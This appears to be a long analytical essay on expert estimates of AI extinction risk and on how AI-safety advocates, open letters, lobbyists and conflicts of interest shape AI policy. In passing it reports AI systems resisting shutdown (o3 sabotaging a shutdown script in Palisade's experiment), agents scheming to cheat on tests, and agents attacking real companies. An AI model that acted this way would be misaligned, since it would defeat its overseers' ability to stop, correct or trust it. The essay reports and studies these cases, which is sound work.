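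Field asked people whether they agreed with various statements, and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one large machine-learning conference, but also about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his own contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship. About one in ten replied. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. An advocate on either side could quote one result and leave out the other.

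Field also compared safety researchers with the other respondents. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers rated the claim that people overstate the risks at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The gap is large, but the safety group was tiny. All nine of its published averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers rated the statements.

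In a newer survey, also small, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 30% found it very plausible that an AI system capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect to be good. The survey followed weeks of news about runaway agents and resignations, which may have influenced both who answered and what they thought.

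The least representative samples are of people who have agreed to speak in public. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of AI developers. One put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and another at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade describes the sample as unrepresentative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams were overrepresented.

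### Forecasters against specialists

Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, so the Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for an excellent record on short-range questions. In its tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%. Both groups answered the same question, so the gap must come from differences between the people asked.

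The institute later scored the short-range forecasts that had come due by 2025. Overall, specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists about 9%. The specialists came closer on AI, but people who did well on short-range questions overall did not have noticeably higher or lower estimates of existential risk than people who did badly. The results therefore give little reason to prefer either group's estimates of extinction risk, though they do count against anyone who was confident in 2022 that AI progress would be slow.

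In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed by having people from each work together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an "adversarial collaboration" in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned group. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote and argued by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

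Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Argument didn't account for all of this small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

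These medians are sometimes useful for showing how far apart informed people can be, but not what experts in general think, because Rosenberg and colleagues picked people who disagreed. With a different 22 people, the gap could have been any size.

The project found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the sceptics had not simply failed to listen. The sceptics also expected powerful AI. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields, compared with 88% for the concerned group. The groups differed over what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI at 40% and the sceptics put it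 at 30%, counting a large fall in population or well-being as well as extinction.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. A consistent forecaster can't expect in advance to move in a particular direction. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25%, and there is a 20% chance of a discovery that would cut her estimate to 6.2%. If the discovery doesn't happen, her estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because the two possibilities must average out at what she believes now:

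$$0.2\times 6.2\%+0.8\times 29.7\%=25\%$$

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to only about 21.5. Most of the disagreement therefore depends on things neither side expects to learn this decade.

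### A Delphi study and a standing panel

The Delphi method gathers expert opinions without a meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers show everyone the group's answers and reasons, the experts answer again, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous, and a second round lets people correct answers that rested on a misunderstanding. But the method can't make up for a badly chosen panel. If all its members share a mistaken assumption, they will probably confirm it to one another.

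In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-designed weapons, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy. Assuming organisations carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons.

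The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the others. Dividing $100 billion by a million deaths gives $100,000 a life, far less than rich countries normally spend to prevent a death. A large cyberattack could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues accept that their thresholds may not be equivalent and describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies.

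The separate estimates are also hard to add up. Even if governments and companies took practical precautions, the panel put every one of the 24 risks above 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be more than

$$1-0.95^{24}\approx 71\%$$

The estimates are not independent, because an AI-designed virus could count under two or three headings, so the panel's expectation must be lower than this combined figure. But nobody asked the panel for a combined figure, and some members might have revised their answers if they had seen this one.

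The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, which answers new questions every few months, gives a very different impression. Its early results showed that AI experts disagree about how much progress to expect. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the panel expected much less than the heads of the leading AI developers did. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The experts answered separately for a future in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

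The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who held both 2100 estimates, and thought the chance of rapid progress was one in four and of slow progress three in four, would put the overall risk by 2100 at 4%. Quoting the 10% without saying that it assumes rapid progress would more than double this person's estimate.

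### Comparing the results

| Study | Who answered | What they judged | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 round | 2,778 authors of AI papers (1,321 on this question) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round, reported by Portfolio | 1,580 authors of AI papers | The same | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
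| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | Their greatest worry about AI | No date | 3% named existential risk |
| Field | 111 people in machine learning or AI safety | "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | No date | 43% agreed |
| Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament | AI specialists and superforecasters | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | About 3% and 0.4% |
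| Rosenberg and colleagues | 11 concerned specialists and 11 sceptics | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | Medians 20% and 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | AI experts | AI-related deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

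Estimates clearly depend on who is surveyed. In the tournament, superforecasters' and specialists' answers to the same question differed by a factor of about eight. The self-selected audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk also gave much higher estimates than AI Impacts' respondents had given to almost the same question in 2023. Kestin and Soares list other possible reasons for that gap, including AI progress in the two years between the surveys.

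The question asked affects the results at least as much as the choice of experts. The same 2026 panel's estimate for 2100 changed by a factor of five when the assumed speed of AI progress changed. Superforecasters usually give lower estimates than experts, but when the institute asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. Superforecasters therefore thought serious harm from AI was likely, even though they doubted in the tournament and the adversarial collaboration that it would destroy humanity this century.

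Most of the contrast between the last two rows of the table also comes from the question. The panel's threshold for deaths is roughly 800 times as high as the Delphi study's, which is a million people, or about one in 8,000 of those alive. But the sample or the method probably explains some of the contrast. The median expert on the panel gave a one in four chance that the smaller event, AI killing 50 people in any way, would happen by 2031. That estimate apparently assumes it happens by 2050, which makes the overall chance about 16%. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure, 21.5%, for much worse harm from only one of their 24 risks. They could count damage to democracy, which the panel could not, and Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very worried members can pull upward. People willing to answer three rounds of questions about AI risk may also be more worried about it than most.

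### Should officials use p(doom)?

In the AI safety community, a person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should disregard these numbers. They republished the essay in October 2026 because they thought the estimates had become more influential but no more rigorous. They object that a figure such as 10% looks like the output of a tested method when it isn't. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a figure.

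The most familiar way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no good reference class. People have suggested the extinction of other species, the industrial revolution and deadly industrial accidents, but none of these shows whether developers will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group started from the large mammals that died out after humans arrived on their continents, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Their estimates ended up more than a hundredfold apart.

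A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids, where scientists can combine the physics of a collision with evidence of past impacts. An AI catastrophe would depend on inventions nobody has made and on the decisions of companies and governments. No theory predicts those well enough to calculate the risk.

That leaves subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly someone believes something after thinking about it. Every probability in the table is of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events this rare. Doing well on elections or oil prices doesn't show it, and the tournament's scoring supports them. They also argue that in a democracy, a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by forbidding companies to release the full workings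 of an AI model, owes those people a justification, and that a reasonable opponent doesn't have to accept "experts feel that the risk is 10%" as one.

Defenders of p(doom) mostly accept that the numbers are subjective. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus argues that probabilities make people accountable, since others can see who keeps getting AI progress right, and that they work well alongside scenarios and verbal descriptions. The blog post *how do we make uncertainty usable* calls the objection to subjective probabilities misguided, but suggests trying to produce numbers that ordinary risk-management procedures would accept. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes "confidence triplets", which use three numbers instead of one, to handle evidence that is indirect, subjective and conflicting.

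Officials also can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to put a number on it, because if they do nothing, they are acting as though it is small enough to ignore. They may not need a precise figure. A commenter on Hanania's article argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because in either case the aim should be to make the chance hundreds or thousands of times smaller. A sceptic in the adversarial collaboration went further and saw no reason to treat a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity differently from a 25% chance.

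This is right for precautions with few drawbacks. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is. In a world of eight billion people, the rule would save an expected 136 million lives if the risk were 17%, 16 million if it were 2%, and nearly a million if it were the sceptics' 0.12%. If the rule does little harm, it's worth having in all three cases. Now suppose a government is considering a worldwide halt to AI research that would also cut the risk by a tenth, and would delay medical advances that would have saved 50 million people. It should go ahead if the risk is 17% but not if it is 2%. The more drastic the policy, the more the decision depends on the unreliable risk estimate, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for drastic policies.

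The arithmetic also assumes that someone knows how much a policy would reduce the risk, which can't be learned from a person's p(doom). Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some forecasters may give low estimates because they expect governments to restrain AI. An official who concludes from those estimates that no restraint is needed has misunderstood them. It would help more to ask the same experts for two estimates, one with a given policy and one without it. The Delphi study came close to this. With practical precautions in place, the number of risks to which its panel gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five.

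## By what routes do these experts influence AI policy?

A minister is likely to hear about AI risk from a signed letter, a member of her staff, a lobbyist with a draft bill or a researcher with a demonstration. She rarely asks experts for probabilities and calculates a policy from them. Specialists have reached governments in similar ways on nuclear arms, the ozone layer and other subjects, and political scientists have a theory about when they succeed in influencing policy.

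### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised specialists with an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

1. values that give them a reason to act
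2. beliefs about what causes a problem, and so about which policies would help
3. standards for deciding whether a claim in their field is sound
4. a common policy project, which they presumably think will make people better off.

These networks matter most when politicians are uncertain. After a shock, a government may not know what its interests are. Specialists can explain how one event leads to another, say who would win and lose from a policy, and help write it. If they also take jobs in ministries and international bodies, their influence can outlast the crisis.

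Haas separates epistemic communities from interest groups by how they respond to unwelcome evidence. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the dispute over whaling, for example, the cetologists, who study whales, were the epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition. Haas doesn't claim that epistemic communities are right, since members who agree on what they know can all be mistaken.

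*The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023) treats doubts about Haas's criteria as the most serious objection to the idea of epistemic communities. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complains that most later researchers studied only groups of scientists, although Haas had allowed for other professions.

### Does the AI safety community fit?

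It comes closest to fitting the concept in its values and policy project. Its members want to prevent a catastrophe, and most want governments to test or restrain the most capable systems. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied the concept to AI researchers more generally and found that they had access to top decision-makers in companies and governments. It also noted doubts about whether specialists in military AI were coherent enough as a group to match the nuclear scientists and strategists who influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

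The community fits Haas's criteria of shared causal beliefs and shared standards of proof less well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out what researchers from around the world agree scientists should study. But people can agree that a question deserves research and still give very different answers to it, and estimates of the risk of extinction still differ enormously. Some members trust experiments on current models, some trust arguments about future ones, and others trust forecasters with good records. Haas classes groups with common aims but a disputed body of knowledge as interest groups and social movements.

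The AI safety community therefore resembles an epistemic community when its members report whether a particular model deceived its testers, but it resembles a social movement when they campaign on the risk of extinction. Their opponents fit the definition of an epistemic community even less well, because a chip company, a civil rights group and a cognitive scientist may all doubt the extinction warnings and agree on little else.

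Members also might not withdraw if the evidence turned against them. Haas observes that the ties within such a network support people whose beliefs are unpopular and discourage them from recanting later. Someone who has built a career, a circle of friends and a public reputation around AI risk, or around scepticism about it, would find it hard to announce that she had been wrong.

### Open letters

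In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It invited AI scientists and other public figures to sign, and more than 350 initially did, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

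The statement didn't ask governments to restrict anything. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* contrasts it with a letter from two months earlier, which called for a pause in training and which Elon Musk was the only AI company leader to sign. A chief executive gives up very little by endorsing a priority, so the statement's longer list of famous names may reflect its milder request as much as greater alarm.

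The statement's wording reached government quickly. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was open for signature by employees of AI developers. It warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

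A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. More arrived later, and the software developer Simon Willison gives a total of 1,324. Signing required a job at one of the companies but no particular expertise. The list includes several chief scientists, as well as a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a rough count of the share of each company's staff who had signed the letter by that evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

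| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic employed about a fifth of these people but supplied half of the signatures. Around 96% of the staff had not signed, so the letter has the same weakness as a survey with a low response rate. It is good evidence that many senior people wanted this option, but it can't show what the typical employee thought.

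The people who signed also disagreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments some of them left on the website. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. thezvi praises the wording for making such broad support possible, while Nate Soares, who wants much stronger action, complained that its vagueness hid the danger from readers. Both are probably right about the wording's effect. A legislator could safely conclude that the signatories wanted the government to prepare, but not that they agreed on how likely a catastrophe was.

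OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so it wasn't a staff revolt. Two non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the letter's language and that he had discussed slowing AI development with White House officials. This suggests that the companies had access to the White House without the letter.

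The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists three objections that critics immediately raised to the letter: China may not slow down if American companies do, the chief executives who signed could simply slow their own companies, and the rules might keep smaller competitors out. The signatories partly concede the first, which is why they asked for an international effort. The letter answers the second by pointing out that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Whether the third is true depends on the details of the rules, which the letter does not specify.

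### Staff whose salaries donors pay

Experts can also work inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit funded largely by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that these fellows belonged to a network that was steering Washington's attention toward long-term risks. Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies and that its fellows worked for the offices that hosted them.

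Paying for experts to work in Congress is an old practice. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists there since the 1970s, and many offices couldn't otherwise afford a specialist. The specific concern about Horizon is that the same donor also paid for much of the research, career advice and advocacy that these offices would come across.

Even if Horizon's reply is true, it does not settle this concern. If most applicants hear about such a programme through the AI safety community, self-selection can shape the fellows' advice without anyone instructing them, and a legislator with only one AI adviser may never meet someone who would have framed the subject differently. To find out whether this happened, researchers would have to compare the bills and hearings of offices that hosted fellows with those of similar offices that did not. Politico established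 that the fellows had access, but did not establish that they changed any votes.

### Drafting bills and lobbying for them

Advocacy groups also write their own proposals and try to persuade legislators to adopt them. Encode and the AI Policy Network lobby Congress, as does ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for regulation.

The clearest case of these experts drafting legislation is SB 1047, a Californian bill that CAIS helped to write, according to Bareis and colleagues. The bill proposed an oversight board, compulsory safety tests and legal liability for developers, and it was aimed at catastrophic harm from models more advanced than any then in existence. The state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

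Its author, the state senator Scott Wiener, later introduced a narrower bill that relied mainly on transparency. Encode was among its sponsors, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. By September 2026 there were three such state laws that their lead authors called the strongest in the country, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They argued that recent reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests and hacking real companies should serve as a warning.

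### Briefings and demonstrations

Legislators may believe in a danger more readily if they can see it demonstrated. Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems behave when they get out of control, runs experiments that people without technical training can follow. In a 2025 experiment, its researchers told AI models to solve a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a script would soon shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in seven of 100 runs, even though the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.

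This result doesn't show that o3 wanted to survive, because the model may simply have learned in training that finishing tasks earns a reward. But a politician who sees it may remember the sabotage and forget the doubts about its cause.

In a job advertisement, Palisade Research said its staff had been in contact with Congress for about a year and a half. It wanted someone to brief more offices, plan around bills that Congress has to pass, and develop "floor-ready" proposals that an office could take to its legislative lawyers. The advertisement is good evidence of how much access Palisade was seeking, but it mentions no bill that resulted.

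Researchers who can measure something also have an advantage. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), which records a discussion among researchers, credits the AI safety community with influencing the spread of national AI safety institutes and international summits. It attributes this success partly to structured tests with numerical results and partly to practical proposals that governments could add to existing rules. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on the participants' reflections, without a comparison to countries where the community was less active.

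### What reaches the agenda

Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Experts can influence a decision without recommending anything, by determining which options a politician thinks she has.

These routes draw more attention to some harms than to others. A laboratory can test whether a model will help someone break into a computer, but will find it much harder to test whether an employer will use the model to avoid hiring older workers, or whether a few companies will come to control the economy. Specialists who chose their careers because of catastrophic risk are also more likely to build tests for catastrophes than for discrimination.

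The policies that experts favor depend on which harm they consider most important. Safety tests, emergency shutdowns and limits on the speed of research look like the obvious policies if the main danger is that humans lose control of an AI system, but competition law or public ownership may seem more natural if the main danger is the power of AI companies. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none considered who would own the technology or the infrastructure it needs. A legislator who relied on this literature would find very little about competition law or public ownership.

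Some people are absent from expert advocacy because nobody invited them, and others because they keep quiet. Only employees of AI developers could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so it left out independent researchers, workers whose jobs AI may replace, and nearly everyone in poorer countries. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that people had long avoided speaking too publicly because they feared seeming too alarmist. If he is right, the public debate before 2026 may have understated how worried experts were, and organised advocacy may have made them seem more united than they were.

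### Does talk of extinction displace present harms?

In the AlgorithmWatch article *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that warnings of extinction have served AI companies well. Tobacco companies delayed regulation by insisting that scientists needed more evidence of harm. AI companies, he says, have taken the new approach of drawing attention to enormous future harms, so that present harms look small and only the makers of AI seem able to control it.

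Kayser-Bril supports this with a sequence of events. Before 2023, official lists of AI risks in Washington and Brussels covered documented problems and did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, Musk and others called for a pause that none of them observed. In September, von der Leyen repeated the warning of extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology.

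The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it also fits others. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and the sudden jump in what AI could do would have changed officials' lists of risks even if no executive had spoken. He also attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but CAIS published it, and many of the signatories were academics with no company to protect. He doesn't claim to have found a secret plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked and pushed ahead with it.

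Bareis and colleagues make the argument more cautiously. They write that extinction scenarios attract attention because the stakes are so high, and they cite critics who think bills such as SB 1047 have steered American debate away from immediate problems. They also name the investor Marc Andreessen among those whose political ties have helped move existential risk to the centre of US policy, which is a weak example because he is one of the best-known opponents of AI safety regulation. Neither they nor Kayser-Bril measured whether attention to present harms fell.

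The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which most participants already considered more serious.

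This is strong evidence against the idea that worrying about one thing makes people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because committees have limited time and hours spent on superintelligence can't be spent on face recognition. Years of campaigning may also affect people differently from headlines seen once in an experiment.

The agenda of the incoming US Congress suggests that even legislatures can address both extinction risk and present harms. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (November 2026), a law firm's guide, describes a proposed ban on superintelligence and a bill to require shutdown switches. It also describes proposals on workers' welfare and on data centres' use of energy and water, and lists civil rights among the new majority's likely priorities. Voters had just passed more than 40 ballot measures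 to restrict data centres. Present harms still get political attention, though nobody knows how much more they would have received without the warnings of extinction.

### Money and lobbying against regulation

Opponents of AI safety regulation have the same routes and often more money. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that raises money for election campaigns, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Andreessen co-founded. It campaigns for light national rules and against a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These were early commitments rather than final election spending, but Leading the Future's total was about five times as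 large as Anthropic's contribution.

A company and its leaders don't always take the same side. Brockman backed Leading the Future, and OpenAI later endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed that letter on the same day that his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A few days earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had supported a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign it. All of these positions involve financial interests.

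Chipmakers have had access that few safety advocates could match. In December 2025, after months of private lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the Trump administration changed its position and agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, though none had yet shipped. Officials may have had reasons of their own, but this is at least as strong an example of influence as any the AI safety community can show at federal level.

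### When has a law or decision changed?

An expert's meeting with a politician is easy to document but is weak evidence of influence. Haas points out that politicians sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to share the blame if it fails. To measure influence, he and his colleagues compared policymakers' thinking and actions over time, and compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it wasn't.

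By that standard, the state laws are the best evidence that AI safety advocates have changed policy. In California, outside groups worked on a bill, lost, and then supported a weaker one that passed. Their influence was limited, since the governor accepted transparency only after rejecting the stronger measures. A comparison with similar states where no such group was active would strengthen the evidence.

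Several important federal decisions came before the advocacy that might seem to explain them. Fortune (2026) reports that in the two months before the letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. The letter can't have caused either decision. In June, also before the letter, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety assessments and independent audits. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face shortly before the letter came out, so even the later proposals may owe more to that attack than to the letter.

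The letter did give politicians and executives a phrase and a request to build on. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, linked it to his bill on shutdown switches. On 30 November Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that included independent testing, power for the government to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, answered that slowing down wasn't enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. At least among these participants, the disagreement had moved from whether Congress should restrain AI development to how much. None of these federal proposals had become law by the start of December.

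In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rob Wiblin explains how hard it will be to pass binding rules on AI. President Trump opposes such rules and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress agreed, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin therefore suggests starting with measures that both parties already like, such as stopping China from stealing AI models, and adding others to bills that Congress has to pass. 80,000 Hours now publishes legislative strategy, which shows how far the AI safety community has moved from career advice into politics.

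## Are advocates who work for AI developers conflicted?

Many of the people who ask legislators to restrain AI work for the companies that build it, including everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Some listeners distrust them because those companies pay them, while others trust them more because they seem to be speaking against their employers' interests. Either reaction can be right, depending on what the speaker stands to gain or lose.

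The political theorist Dennis Thompson discussed doctors and medical researchers in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's health. The definition describes a person's situation, so a person can have a conflict without being biased. A doctor who owns part of a scanning clinic has a conflict whenever she considers sending a patient there, even if she only sends people who need a scan. Thompson favoured rules for such situations because outsiders can rarely tell what motivated a decision.

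He also thought that bias is more likely when the secondary interest is large, the relationship is long and close, and the person has a lot of discretion. It does more harm when the decision affects many people and nobody reviews it. Senior staff at AI developers meet almost all of these conditions. Their discretion is especially wide, because no data can yet contradict an estimate of extinction risk.

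By this definition, an employee of an AI developer who advises legislators about AI has a conflict of interest whichever side she takes.

### Which way each interest pushes

A tobacco company's money pushed its scientists in one direction, towards saying that smoking was safe. The interests around AI push in both directions.

| Interest | Who has it | Likely effect on what they say |
|---|---|---|
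| Salary and shares | Developers' staff and founders | Play the danger down, if alarm would bring delays, strict laws or a lower share price |
| Publicity | Developers that are raising money or selling models | Play it up, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful |
| Rules that rivals would struggle to meet | Large developers | Play it up |
| A reputation for safety | Developers that recruit worried researchers or sell to cautious customers | Play up the danger of AI in general and play down the danger of their own models |
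| Grants and jobs in AI safety | Charities and independent researchers | Play it up |
| Sales of chips or competing models | Chip companies, other AI businesses and their investors | Play it down |

The first of these interests became much larger on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. The company raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders had a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that the 5,300 employees together held an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each. If the estimate includes the founders' shares, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million, and recent recruits probably have much less. Employees other than the founders could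 sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price afterwards.

Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press for a change. As a partial safeguard, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and win a majority vote of the shareholders. Tallarita thinks that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could use this power to neutralise the trustees.

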